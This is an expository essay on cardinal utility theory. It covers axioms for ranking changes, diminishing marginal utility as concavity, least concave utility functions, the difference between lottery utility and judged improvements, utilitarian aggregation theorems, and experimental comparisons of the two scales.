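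Both definitions treat the answers as error-free. In *The Axiomatic Method in the Empirical Sciences*, Suppes wrote that perhaps the most interesting open problem in the foundations of measurement was the lack of a satisfactory theory covering both a measurement procedure and its errors. He had pointed out in 1951 that a balance which cannot detect small differences in mass will not produce a transitive ranking, because that requires a perfectly sensitive instrument.

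People cannot always distinguish improvements of slightly different sizes. Suppose a man measures changes in income by x − y but cannot distinguish two changes unless these amounts differ by more than 1. Then [x,y] ≥ [z,w] when x − y ≥ z − w − 1. His ranking is complete and continuous. It satisfies crossover, because he ties [x,y] with [z,w] when x + w and y + z differ by at most 1, and swapping y and z does not change this condition. It also satisfies consistency with the preference derived from it. But he ties a gain of 1 with a gain of 2, and a gain of 2 with a gain of 3, while ranking a gain of 3 above a gain of 1. He violates only transitivity, and his values are coherent. An experimenter who counted these answers as evidence against cardinal utility would be mistaking the limits of his discrimination for a feature of his tastes.

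### Where the blame falls

When the axioms are independent, each one corresponds to a distinct way a person can depart from the theory. If only completeness fails, there are some changes she cannot compare. If only crossover fails, she responds to something about a change besides the difference between its ends, such as where it leaves her. If only continuity fails, some threshold matters to her out of proportion to the distance on either side of it. A theorist describing such a person knows which axiom to relax. Gerasimou's theorem, for example, keeps consistency and gives up the additive form.

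A redundant axiom makes this diagnosis unreliable. Suppose the wine drinker embarrassed by large gifts gives us only her judgements about transitions. Her answers violate consistency, one of Hosoya's three axioms, so we might try to accommodate them by dropping that axiom and keeping the other two, crossover and continuity. But when wine comes in any quantity, crossover and continuity imply consistency, so no ranking that satisfies them can contain her answers.

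Her embarrassment also affects the comparisons that crossover covers. If she can name a starting quantity from which four bottles and five seem equally good improvements, crossover fails there. If she can't, because her judgement switches abruptly when she has, say, one bottle in the cupboard, continuity fails. The two failures call for different models of her preferences. In the first, the value of a gift depends smoothly on what she already has, while in the second she follows a rule about when a gift becomes too generous.

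## Diminishing marginal utility as a statement about preferences

Economists have traditionally held that marginal utility falls as a person gets more of a good, so that each further loaf adds less utility than the one before. This is Gossen's first law, named after the nineteenth-century German economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen. With ordinal utility, whether the law holds depends on which utility function we choose. But if a person's ranking of changes has a difference representation, any two such representations differ only by a positive affine transformation, which multiplies every slope by the same positive number. If marginal utility falls on one of them, it falls on all of them, so whether the law holds depends only on her preferences.

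### The ordinal substitute

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, replaced Gossen's law with one that a ranking of baskets can express. Suppose a woman gives up bread one loaf at a time, and each time receives just enough wine to leave her as well off as before. Hicks and Allen assumed that she needs more wine for the second loaf than for the first. Her indifference curves then bend towards the origin, and economists call such preferences convex.

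Pareto at first added another condition, that a woman should also ask more wine for a loaf when her stock of wine grows and her stock of bread stays the same. Hicks and Allen rejected it. It fails if bread is an inferior good, one that people buy less of as they grow richer, because she may then accept less wine for a loaf as her stock of wine grows.

Their law compares trades that leave her equally well off. It cannot tell us whether her first improvement is greater than her second.

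### Halfway between two baskets

Hosoya states a general form of Gossen's law for a ranking of changes. For any two baskets x and y, let z = ½x + ½y, the basket with the average quantity of each good. The condition is

[z,x] ≥ [y,z].

Diminishing marginal utility requires that, if y is better than x, the first half of the way from x to y is at least as great an improvement as the second half. Half is measured in quantities, so we can find the halfway point without knowing anything about utility. For incomes, the condition means that the utility midpoint of any two never exceeds their average, which is true of the woman whose utility is the square root of income. A man who owes 100 and gains little from paying half of it may rank [100,50] above [50,0], and that one ranking would be enough to refute the law for him.

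With several goods, the condition covers movements in every direction, so it requires more than falling marginal utility for each good. Suppose a person's utility is (bw)^¾, where b is her bread and w her wine. If she has one bottle of wine, then 0, 1 and 2 loaves give her utilities of 0, 1 and 1.68, so a second loaf adds less than the first. The same holds for bottles. But the baskets (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) have utilities of 0, 1 and 2.83, so when she gets more of both goods together, the second step adds more than the first. Her preferences satisfy the law of Hicks and Allen but violate Hosoya's condition.

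In the other direction, diminishing marginal utility does imply convex preferences. Suppose x and y are equally good but their average z is worse than both. Then going from x to z is a loss and going from z to y is a gain, which contradicts [z,x] ≥ [y,z]. So z is at least as good as x and y, as convex preferences require.

### Why the condition is equivalent to concavity

A function u is concave when its graph never falls below the straight line joining two of its points. In symbols, for any baskets x and y and any fraction t between 0 and 1,

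u((1 − t)x + ty) ≥ (1 − t)u(x) + tu(y).

Hosoya proved that a continuous difference representation on a convex set of baskets is concave exactly when the ranking of changes satisfies his midpoint condition.

If u is concave, taking t = ½ gives 2u(z) ≥ u(x) + u(y). Rearranging gives u(z) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z), which means [z,x] ≥ [y,z].

For the converse, suppose the midpoint condition holds.

1. The same rearrangement in reverse shows that u(z) is at least the average of u(x) and u(y). So u is on or above the straight line at t = ½.
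2. The basket a quarter of the way from x to y is halfway between x and z. Its utility is therefore at least ½u(x) + ½u(z), which is at least ¾u(x) + ¼u(y). So u is on or above the line at t = ¼, and likewise at t = ¾.
3. Each further halving works in the same way. Every new point is halfway between two old ones where u is on or above the line, and the height of the line at the new point is the average of its heights at the old ones. This covers every dyadic fraction.
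4. Dyadic fractions come arbitrarily near any t. Since u is continuous and weak inequalities survive limits, the inequality holds for every t.

The utility u is strictly concave if [z,x] > [y,z] whenever x and y differ. Under this condition, u lies strictly above the line at every dyadic fraction between 0 and 1. At any other t between 0 and 1, taking limits gives only a weak inequality, but there are dyadic fractions r and s with 0 < r < t < s < 1. Since we already know that u is concave, its value at t is at least the corresponding weighted average of its values at r and s. Both of those values are strictly above the line, so the value at t is too.

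Step 4 requires continuity. A discontinuous function f with f(s + t) = f(s) + f(t) for all numbers s and t always satisfies the midpoint condition with equality, but it is not concave.

### Having some concave utility function

For a long time economists asked the weaker question of which preferences have at least one concave utility function. Debreu (1983), in *Least concave utility functions*, first published in 1976, credits Bruno de Finetti with raising and answering it in 1949. The question is trivial for a single good such as income, because the concave function u(x) = x represents the preferences of anyone who prefers more. With several goods, preferences must be convex to have a concave utility function, but convexity is not sufficient.

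Schummer (1998), in *A Pedagogical Example of Non-concavifiable Preferences*, gives a counterexample using baskets of two goods whose quantities add up to 4. The consumer likes b = (2,2) best, and on each side of b she prefers baskets closer to b. She is indifferent between a = (1,3) and c = (3,1). Suppose she is also indifferent between the basket a fraction s of the way from c to b and the basket a fraction s² of the way from a to b. For example, she likes the basket halfway from c to b exactly as much as the basket a quarter of the way from a to b.

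Suppose she has a concave utility function u. There are baskets on both sides of a, so u cannot be infinitely steep there, and some number K exists such that going a fraction s² of the way from a to b adds at most Ks² to u(a). Going a fraction s of the way from c to b adds the same amount, so the gain per unit of s is at most Ks, which approaches zero near c. But if u is concave, the gain per unit of s near c must be at least the average gain over the whole way from c to b, which is positive. So no concave u exists. Schummer sketches how to extend these preferences to all baskets while keeping the indifference curves smooth and strictly convex. However such a consumer ranks changes by size, she must violate Hosoya's midpoint condition somewhere.

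Yakar Kannai gave general conditions in 1977. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Concavifying the Quasiconcave*, extend them to other spaces, and their calculation explains what the conditions have to achieve. Start from a smooth utility function f with convex preferences, and look for an increasing g that makes g(f) concave. Along any straight line on which f is changing, the second derivative of g(f) is at most zero when

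g″/g′ ≤ −f″/(f′)².

The left-hand side depends only on the level of utility, so it must be low enough for every basket on an indifference curve. If the right-hand side has no lower bound along some curve, no g can work. If it has a lower bound on each curve, the integral of those bounds between any two levels of utility must also be finite.

Hosoya finds Kannai's conditions too complicated to interpret economically and hard to check even mathematically. They also concern only whether a person's ranking of baskets can be represented by a concave scale, whereas the midpoint condition concerns whether the scale that fits her ranking of changes is concave. A person whose utility for income is x² satisfies Kannai's conditions but not the midpoint condition.

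Purchases provide little evidence on the weaker question. Sydney Afriat found in 1967 that concavity has no testable implications for a finite record of what someone buys at various prices, as Chambers and Echenique (2006) recall in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*. *Demand properties of concavifiable preferences* derives necessary conditions on demand, but they restrict only what happens in a limit.

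### The least concave utility function

Debreu showed that if a preference relation has concave utility functions, one of them is least concave, meaning that every other one is a concave transformation of it. Rockafellar (2022), in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations*, gives a short proof that the least concave function is unique up to the choice of unit and zero. If u₁ and u₂ are both least concave, then u₂ = θ₁(u₁) and u₁ = θ₂(u₂), with θ₁ and θ₂ both concave. θ₁ and θ₂ are inverses, and the inverse of an increasing concave function is convex, so each is both concave and convex, and therefore affine.

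A ranking of baskets thus yields a cardinal utility without any judgements about changes. Rockafellar proves that, when preferences are smooth and their indifference curves are curved everywhere, a smooth least concave utility function exists on any closed and bounded set of baskets with positive quantities. He concludes that an agent can essentially rely on cardinal utility.

The uniqueness comes from choosing the least curved function, so the differences in utility need not match anyone's judgements. For someone who prefers more income, the least concave utility function is income x itself, since every concave utility function is a concave transformation of x. It does not fit the woman with utility √x, who values equal raises less as her income grows. If a person satisfies the midpoint condition, her difference representation is some concave transformation of the least concave function,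 and only her ranking of changes can show which one. Kannai (1992), in *Non-standard concave utility functions*, found that if utilities may take values in an extended number system, the real-valued function is no longer least concave, except in certain finite or piecewise linear cases.

### Smooth indifference curves on a kinked scale

Gossen's law usually refers to derivatives, but a concave function can have kinks. Hosoya therefore asked when a person's difference representation has continuous derivatives. He considered a person whose preferences over baskets of n goods satisfy Shapley's three axioms and the midpoint condition, and who prefers one basket to another whenever it has more of every good. On baskets with a positive quantity of every good, her utility has continuous derivatives that are never all zero at once exactly when two conditions hold.

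- **Debreu's smoothness.** The pairs of baskets that tie form a smooth surface. This concerns only her preferences between baskets.
- **Line smoothness.** Take baskets with the same quantity of every good, and write f(a,b) for the quantity whose utility is halfway between those of b − a and b + a. As a shrinks to zero, the gap b − f(a,b) must shrink faster than a.

If the utility scale is smooth, the gap between an interval's utility midpoint and the ordinary average of its endpoints shrinks faster than the interval's width. For example, if utility along this line is the square root of quantity, the gap for the interval from b − a to b + a is roughly a²/(4b), which is negligible compared with a when a is small relative to b.

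Hosoya's example of a failure starts from v = √(x₁x₂), whose indifference curves are smooth. Utility is v − 1 when v is at most 1, and (v − 1)/2 when v is larger. The indifference curves are unchanged, but marginal utility suddenly halves when the person reaches one unit of each good. Her utility midpoint between 0.6 and 1.4 units of each good is 0.9 units of each. Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 raises utility by 0.3, and so does moving from 0.9 to 1.4, which adds 0.1 before the kink and 0.2 after it. In general, the midpoint of 1 − a and 1 + a is 1 − a/4, so its distance from 1 is always a quarter of a and line smoothness fails. The utility is still concave. The kink shows up only in her ranking of changes, not in her choices between baskets.

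Conversely, someone who needs left and right shoes in pairs has the utility min(x₁,x₂), which rises at a constant rate along the line of equal quantities, but her indifference curves have corners.

### Complements and substitutes

In the late nineteenth century Rudolf Auspitz and Richard Lieben, and after them Francis Edgeworth and Pareto, used utility to define complementary goods. Two goods are complements if having more of one raises the marginal utility of the other, and substitutes if it lowers it. For a smooth u, the distinction depends on the sign of the second derivative u₁₂, the rate at which the marginal utility of good 1 changes as the quantity of good 2 grows.

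The sign changes with the utility function. The three functions below represent the same preferences over bread and wine, and all three are concave.

| Utility function | Second loaf, with one bottle | Second loaf, with two bottles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(bw) | 0.41 | 0.59 | Complements |
| log(bw) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Neither |
| −1/(bw) | 0.50 | 0.25 | Substitutes |

Hicks and Allen showed that, in general, replacing u by F(u) turns u₁₂ into F′u₁₂ + F″u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the marginal utilities. Since F″ can have either sign, the replacement can change the sign of u₁₂. They therefore set aside the definition based on that sign and proposed one based on demand, which applies only when there are at least three goods.

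Chambers and Echenique considered this objection incomplete, because it shows only that the sign at one point is arbitrary. It leaves open whether assuming that goods are complements everywhere restricts how people choose. They proved that it hardly does. On a suitable finite set of baskets, any preference that favors more of every good can be represented by a utility function that makes all goods complements in this sense. The formula suggests why. If F(u) = eᵏᵘ, the sign is that of u₁₂ + ku₁u₂, and a large enough k outweighs any negative u₁₂. But increasing k works against concavity, and assuming both properties does have testable consequences. They give an example of purchases that fit a concave utility function and fit one with complements, but fit none with both properties.

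A ranking of changes fixes the sign. We ask whether the second loaf is a greater improvement for someone with two bottles of wine than for someone with one, that is, whether [(2,2),(1,2)] > [(2,1),(1,1)]. The exchange rule turns this into [(2,2),(2,1)] > [(1,2),(1,1)], so if wine makes bread more valuable, bread also makes wine more valuable. Hosoya adds that a concave, continuously differentiable utility has second derivatives at almost every basket, by a theorem of Alexandrov, so the classification applies almost everywhere.

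The logarithm in the middle row belongs to a family of utility functions that Miyake's *Logarithmically homogeneous preferences* (2016) derives from axioms on the ranking of changes. These functions have the form u = log h, where multiplying every quantity by k multiplies h by a fixed power of k. Doubling any basket therefore adds the same amount to utility, so going from one loaf and one bottle to two of each is as great an improvement as going from ten of each to twenty. Miyake proved that all these functions are strongly concave, and Hosoya notes that the derivation does not use the crossover axiom. A stronger version of one of Miyake's axioms makes utility a weighted sum of the logarithms of the quantities, so no good is a complement or a substitute for any other.

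## What the utility numbers mean: introspection, choice and risk

These results about marginal utility, complements and substitutes are all conditional on a person ranking changes in the way the axioms describe. If she does, she has a cardinal utility. Economists who reject cardinal utility mostly accept the theorem, but doubt that people rank changes like this, or that anyone could find out whether they do.

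### What choices between things leave out

Choices between incomes cannot show which of two increases in income a person considers the greater improvement. Allen raised this objection to Lange, and it left introspection and questioning as the only evidence for how a person ranks changes.

Baccelli and Mongin separate this claim about choices from the ordinalist claim about preferences, that people rank options but not changes between them. Lange and his followers rejected the claim about preferences but accepted the claim about choices, so they had to rely on introspection, whereas Suppes rejected both claims.

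### Asking people

Suppes and Winet wrote that in many areas of economics and statistics there was "little reason to be ashamed of direct appeals to introspection". On Baccelli and Mongin's reading, Suppes considered introspection a source of empirical data and preferred to use choices only because they allow more secure measurement.

Introspective answers are useful only if they concern the thing we want to measure. Suppose we ask two men to compare raises. One takes "greater improvement" to mean more money and ranks raises by their amount. The other ranks them by percentage, so that doubling any income is as good as doubling any other. Both rankings satisfy Shapley's axioms for all incomes above zero, with utilities x and log x, yet both men may only be doing arithmetic. We can use the axioms to reject a ranking that utility differences cannot represent, but not to establish that a ranking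 they can represent measures how much better off a person would be.

A person who calls the change from y to x an improvement should choose x over y, but that choice tests only the direction of the change, not its size.

Another approach is to ask people how hard a choice is, assuming that the easier the choice, the further apart the options are in utility. Adams and Fagot cite a theory by Coombs and Beardslee that derives a ranking of utility differences from such answers. The model in *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) suggests a different explanation for easy choices. In the model, a person is unsure what two options are worth and chooses after receiving some information. The payment she would demand to switch to the other option is a common measure of how strongly she prefers the one she chose. The average payment rises exactly when her information lets her choose better. A higher payment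 can therefore mean that she understands the problem better, even if the options are no further apart.

### Offering exchanges

To get evidence from choices, Suppes and Winet considered a person who owns both x and z. We count [w,x] as at least as great an improvement as [y,z] if she would pay at least as much to replace x with w as to replace z with y. She could also offer work instead of money.

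This makes money part of what she is choosing. Baccelli and Mongin explain that we then have to assume that her preferences between sums of money do not depend on which goods she owns, and that for every replacement some sum exactly balances it. Even then, the payments only rank the improvements. If she minds giving up each further dollar more than the one before, an improvement for which she would pay 20 dollars is more than twice as great as one for which she would pay 10.

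The housewife's choice between swapping her toaster for a waffle iron and swapping her waxer for a blender doesn't involve money. Her choice shows which change she thinks is greater only if her liking for one appliance does not depend on what else she owns. If she uses a toaster and a blender together to make breakfast, she may swap the waxer to own that pair, even though replacing the toaster with a waffle iron would be the greater improvement by itself. Adams and Fagot's model of choices between job candidates makes the same assumption. An employer who values intelligence only in candidates who can also handle people would violate it.

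Some swaps also make a person worse off. She would never make them voluntarily, so an experimenter would have to tell her to choose between two of them. Baccelli and Mongin do not think this a serious objection, because experiments on decisions always put people in artificial situations and give them instructions. They add that we could avoid such questions by asking her to compare the reverse swaps, which are improvements, and using Reversal to infer how she ranks the losses. But this assumes Reversal, which is one of the properties we might want to test.

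The exchange method suits appliances because people can own two at once, but nobody can live on incomes of 16 and 49 at the same time. To offer someone a pair of incomes, we have to spread them over two years, two people or the two outcomes of a coin toss. We must then assume that the parts do not interact, for instance that a good year does not make the next one feel worse. So every version of the method replaces a judgement about one change with a choice between bundles, and adds an assumption about how people value them.

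The third of Debreu's sources of cardinal utility infers utility differences from the frequency of choice. Leonard Savage described a difficulty with this in a letter to Luce, and Baccelli and Mongin retell his example. A boy can hardly decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, but leans slightly towards the pony. He can hardly decide between the pony and a better bicycle either, but leans slightly towards the bicycle. Yet he never hesitates to choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If slight leanings meant small utility differences, the difference between the two bicycles would be the sum of two small differences, but his lack of hesitation would imply that it is large.

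The boy's choices among the three gifts do not violate any axiom by themselves, because the frequencies only have to rank the utility differences. But suppose he takes the better bicycle over the pony 55 times in 100, and the pony over the ordinary bicycle equally often. Among three books, he takes the first over the second 60 times in 100, and the second over the third equally often. By Concatenation, he should then take the first book over the third at least as often as he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If he takes the first book over the third only 70 times in 100, and the better bicycle over the ordinary one more often than that, his choices violate Concatenation and no utility differences can represent them.

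Baccelli and Mongin also doubt that people who choose inconsistently have a ranking of differences to reveal. Theories of random choice describe people who either lack a stable ranking of options or make mistakes in following one. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that, of the kinds of choice Suppes studied, only exchanges under certainty can be evidence of how people rank changes.

### Gains, losses and the starting point

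Preferences are reference-dependent when a person's liking for an option depends on what she already has. Economists usually associate the idea with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who applied it to consumer choice in the early 1990s. *Reference-Dependence and Marginal Utility* (Hudik 2014) traces it to separate papers that Alt, Samuelson and Bernardelli wrote in the late 1930s, during the debate over marginal utility.

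A ranking of transitions can express reference dependence, since every transition has a starting point. One example is the wine drinker who is embarrassed by large gifts when she has no wine. The consistency axiom rules out such cases, so anyone who satisfies Shapley's axioms ranks things the same way wherever she starts.

The axioms do allow one kind of aversion to losses. A man who feels every loss twice as strongly as the matching gain ranks transitions in the same order as someone who weighs both equally, so the utility function we recover from his ranking is correct but does not show his aversion. To detect it, we have to combine a gain with a loss, such as in a coin toss that would raise his utility by 10 or lower it by 5. He would be indifferent to this toss, while someone who weighs both equally would accept it.

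Loss aversion can distort the evidence from exchanges, because a swap always involves giving something up. Suppose the housewife's utilities are 4 for the toaster, 9 for the waffle iron, 2 for the waxer and 6 for the blender. Going from toaster to waffle iron is worth 5 to her, and going from waxer to blender is worth 4. If she gives double weight to whatever she hands over, the toaster swap scores 9 − 8 = 1 and the waxer swap scores 6 − 4 = 2. She then chooses to swap the waxer, although swapping the toaster would raise her utility more.

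### Utility from lotteries

Most economists know cardinal utility from the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which starts from a ranking of lotteries. Their main axiom is independence. If lottery P is better than lottery Q, then a mixture of P with any third lottery is better than the same mixture of Q with that lottery. Given independence, a weak order and a continuity condition, there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its average utility is higher. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

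It also gives a ranking of changes. An even chance of w or z is better than an even chance of y or x exactly when

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x),

which is the same as u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). We could therefore define [w,x] > [y,z] to mean that the person prefers the first lottery. If u is continuous on an interval of incomes, this ranking satisfies all of Shapley's axioms. Crossover holds automatically, as it did for pairs of appliances.

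Suppes worried that people's own probabilities might differ from the official ones. Following an idea of the philosopher Frank Ramsey, he looked for an event that people would be equally willing to bet on or against, and so would treat as having a probability of one half. With Davidson and Sidney Siegel, he found that such events were scarce, because their subjects cared whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die showed an odd or an even number. The experimenters used a die with one of two nonsense syllables, ZEJ or ZOJ, on each face. With stakes of a few cents, they could derive utility functions for some subjects, but the data did not settle whether people maximise expected utility.

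In 1957 Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa warned against reading these utility differences as sizes of improvement. According to Hosoya, they were thinking of John Harsanyi, who had treated lottery utilities this way. As Baccelli and Mongin restate the argument, a utility function gets its meaning from the axioms behind it, and the axioms about lotteries concern only attitudes to risk. Rearranging an inequality between averages into one between differences adds no information about how much better one outcome is than another.

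For the woman whose ranking of changes fits √x, going from 0 to 25 is as great an improvement as going from 25 to 100. If she dislikes risk for its own sake, she may still accept much less than 25 in place of an even chance of 0 or 100. If her lottery utility is the fourth root of income, for example, she is indifferent between this lottery and 6.25 for certain. Going from 0 to 6.25 then adds as much to her lottery utility as going from 6.25 to 100, though by her own account the second change is three times as great as the first. She has two valid cardinal utilities, each unique up to unit and zero.

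Economists commonly hold that a cardinal utility has no meaning outside the domain it comes from. In *An Experimental Comparison of Utility Under Risk and Utility Over Time*, Abdellaoui et al. (2013) trace this view to Luce and Raiffa, among others. Adams and Fagot wrote in 1956 that scales from different kinds of data are logically distinct, and that whether the scales agree is a question for experiment.

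Baccelli and Mongin point out that both scales are cardinal only relative to a format. If differences in u represent a ranking of changes, so do ratios of eᵘ, even though eᵘ is not an affine transformation of u, because e raised to u(w) − u(x) equals eᵘ⁽ʷ⁾ divided by eᵘ⁽ˣ⁾. Similarly, when utilities are positive, the square or the exponential of expected utility ranks lotteries just as well as expected utility does.

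They think this gives utility a lesser status than temperature. But length is in the same position, since we could assign each rod the number e raised to its length and multiply the numbers when we lay rods end to end. The number of equal steps does not depend on the format. For the woman, going from 0 to 9 consists of three steps, each as great as going from 0 to 1. Calling the whole change "three times as great" follows the convention of adding steps, as we do with lengths.

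### A link between the two scales

Qin and Shubik tried to connect lottery utility with Shapley's utility. They used a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility u to assign a number to each alternative, including lotteries, and applied Shapley's axioms to transitions between these numbers. Their theorem states that differences in u must then represent the ranking of transitions.

The theorem is false as stated. Shapley's axioms guarantee an increasing function v such that differences in v(u) rank the transitions. Qin and Shubik conclude that v(u) is an affine transformation of u because lottery utilities are unique up to such transformations. But this uniqueness holds only among functions whose expected values rank the lotteries, and v(u) need not be one of them. Suppose a man values every lottery at its average payoff, so that u(x) = x for payoffs from 0 to 100, and ranks transitions between payoffs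 by differences in their square roots. He satisfies both sets of axioms. Yet he ranks going from 0 to 25 equally with going from 25 to 100, although these changes add 25 and 75 to u.

A condition in one of Qin and Shubik's remarks would connect lottery utility to the difference representation. It requires that an even chance of x or y be as good as an even chance of z or w exactly when [x,w] = [z,y]. If z and w are both the sure amount that is as good as an even chance of x or y, the condition makes that amount the midpoint between x and y. The two utilities then have the same midpoints, so by the argument that supports Lange's claim they differ only in unit and zero. Qin and Shubik present the condition as a consequence of expected utility, but it is an additional assumption about the person. They found the link attractive as a norm and suspected that it would not hold empirically.

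### Two utilitarian theorems

Hosoya's 2023 article approaches the question through social ethics. It combines two theorems about a society in which each person has a ranking of the possible social states and there is also an ethical ranking for society as a whole.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem assumes that individuals and society all rank lotteries over social states by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. It follows that society's lottery utility is a weighted sum of the individual lottery utilities, plus a constant. Charles Harvey proved a parallel result in 1999 for rankings of changes. If two changes that are equal improvements for each person are also equal improvements for society, then society's difference representation is a weighted sum of the individual ones. The weights in both sums are positive if society obeys the Pareto criterion,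 meaning that it prefers one state to another whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference.

Hosoya proved that if both theorems apply to the same society, each person's lottery utility is also a difference representation of her ranking of changes. For such people, Luce and Raiffa's distinction disappears. The theorem needs several further premises:

- The set of social states is connected and all the utilities are continuous.
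- At least two people are not indifferent between all states.
- Any combination of individual utility levels occurs in some state. Hosoya calls this semi-separability.

An example with two people who have separate incomes shows how the proof works. Suppose the first person's lottery utility is √x but her difference representation is x, and all weights are 1. Suppose also that a raise for the second person adds 1 to his lottery utility. By the sum of lottery utilities, his raise is exactly as good as increasing her income from 0 to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9. The sum of difference representations has to rank the same states in the same order, so it must give his raise the values 1, 3 and 5 at once, which is impossible.

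The argument uses nothing specific to lotteries or to changes. Hosoya notes that any third kind of utility that also obeyed a utilitarian theorem would have to agree with the other two. The result therefore resembles Debreu's derivation of cardinal utility from additivity, with people in place of goods. When a ranking of sure states is given by a sum over people, and their utility levels can vary separately, the ranking determines each term of the sum except for the choice of a common unit and a separate zero for each person.

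Without semi-separability, the conclusion can fail. Suppose two people both benefit from a single quantity s between 0 and 1. Their difference representations are √s and s, and their lottery utilities are s² and 2s − s². The sums, √s + s and 2s, rank the states identically, but neither person's difference representation agrees with their lottery utility.

### Which premise is too strong?

Hosoya found the result paradoxical, because neither theorem seems to assume anything that connects risk with the size of improvements, so he examined the premises. Expected utility and difference representations are open to criticism, but without them there would be no two functions to compare. Harsanyi regarded the ethical ranking as one that an individual holds, and an individual can rank changes, so assuming an ethical ranking of changes for society asks for less than it may seem to. Semi-separability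 holds in standard models of exchange and production. It also holds in many models where one person's consumption affects another, if people can receive subsidies or pay taxes.

He blamed Harsanyi's indifference axiom. Suppose a woman is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, and nobody else is affected. Everyone is then indifferent, so under the axiom society must be too. Society therefore has to adopt each person's attitude to risk in matters that concern only that person. Harsanyi had argued that we owe a higher standard of rationality when we act for others. Hosoya thinks that acting for others usually calls for more caution than acting for ourselves, and the axiom rules out that extra caution.

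The axiom has some appeal, because a society that is more cautious on the woman's behalf than she is overrides her judgement about her own life. Harvey's axiom, which Hosoya considers mild, is open to the same kind of objection. If a raise from 0 to 1 and a raise from 99 to 100 are equal improvements for a man, the axiom requires society to count them as equal too. Someone who thinks benefits matter more when they go to badly off people would disagree.

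We can drop Harvey's axiom and keep all the other premises. Let two people have difference representations x₁ and x₂ and lottery utilities √x₁ and √x₂, and let society rank both lotteries and changes by √x₁ + √x₂. Then every premise except Harvey's axiom holds, and each person's two utilities differ. Under Hosoya's theorem, those who distinguish the two utilities can therefore choose which axiom to give up.

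Hosoya also applies the mathematics to a single person with several criteria, such as someone choosing dinner by its taste, salt and sugar. Harsanyi's axiom is less troubling here, since only one person's attitude to risk is involved. But semi-separability now requires a dinner for every combination of taste, salt and sugar, and he says this requirement needs closer scrutiny.

None of these theorems lets us compare utilities between people, because each person's unit is arbitrary. If we multiply one person's utility by 10 and divide her weight by 10, the weighted sum ranks social states as before. The weights come from the ethical ranking we started with. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, treated the scales as a separate part of the problem. He accepted an outcome as the value of a bargaining game only if some set of scaling factors for the players' utilities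 made it both efficient and equitable.

### What experiments have found

Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiments that had used payments or exchanges to measure utility differences. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker made the most direct comparison of judged improvements with choices under risk in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (2007). They interviewed 50 economics students at a French university and kept the answers of 47.

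The experimenters built two standard sequences for each student, both starting at 5,000 French francs, about 800 dollars. One came from lotteries. They looked for the amount t₁ such that the student was indifferent between two lotteries:

- a one-third chance of t₁, and otherwise 1,000 francs
- a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, and otherwise 2,000 francs

They then replaced 5,000 with t₁ to find t₂, and so on up to t₆. Each step makes up for the same loss, a two-thirds chance of getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000. So the steps are equal in utility, even if the student treats a one-third chance as larger or smaller than it is.

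The other sequence used no lotteries. The student named an amount s₂ such that she preferred s₂ to t₁ as strongly as she preferred t₁ to 5,000, and continued in the same way up to s₆. The average amounts in francs were as follows.

| Equal steps above 5,000 | From lotteries | From judged improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
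| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

From the second step on, the money increments grow in both sequences, so marginal utility falls on both scales. The differences between the columns were not statistically significant (p-values from .118 to .211). Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the lottery method also draws on strength of preference, since the student has to feel that t₁ is enough better than 5,000 to offset the loss on the other side.

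They checked the agreement with 34 of the students by asking what sure amounts were as good as particular lotteries. The answers fitted both sequences when the better prize had a one-third chance, but not when it had a two-thirds chance. For a lottery with a two-thirds chance of t₆ and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs, expected utility puts the sure amount two-thirds of the way up the utility scale, at the fourth step. The average answer was 13,329 francs, below the average third step.

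Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory accounts for the gap. It allows people to give a probability more or less weight than its value, and earlier studies had found that they treat a chance of two-thirds as about 0.51 and a chance of one-third roughly correctly. With these weights, the sure amount should be just above the third step, and the four methods no longer differed significantly (p = .6, compared with .001 under expected utility).

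These results support the judgements of improvement but weaken one of Hosoya's premises. If people do not rank lotteries by expected utility, they have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility that could match their ranking of changes. The judgements agreed instead with the utility from prospect theory.

The agreement also has limits. The students received a flat 150 francs, so the large sums were hypothetical. The analysis assumed the same probability weights for everyone, and answers varied too much to test individuals separately. Failing to detect a difference also does not prove there is none, and the judged amounts were higher than the lottery amounts at every step after the first, by 4 per cent at the second and 12 per cent at the sixth.

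The experiment also did not test Alt's or Shapley's axioms, which the judged sequence depends on. If the axioms hold, a student should also judge the improvement from 5,000 to s₂ to be as great as the improvement from t₁ to s₃. The experimenters could have checked this with one more question, but did not.

Other evidence is less favourable to measuring improvements in money. *On the Measurement of Strength of Preference in Units of Money* reports an experiment in which people put a money value on how strongly they preferred one risky option to another. These values were systematically too high compared with their later choices, even though the experimenters had tested their instruments extensively. The data Gerasimou proposes as evidence of intensity include money values of this kind, ratings and response times.

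Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, compared risky and riskless choices using real incentives. Prospect theory predicts that utility curves one way for gains and the other way for losses, and they found this pattern in risky choices but not in riskless ones. Wakker's *Papers, Books, & Their Abstracts* lists a 2022 comment on the step from ordinal riskless utility to cardinal risky utility. Riskless choices between bundles do not determine the curvature of utility, so they cannot conflict with the curvature of a lottery utility. Cardinal scales can conflict only if the riskless data determine utility differences, as the French students' data did when they judged one improvement to be as great as another.
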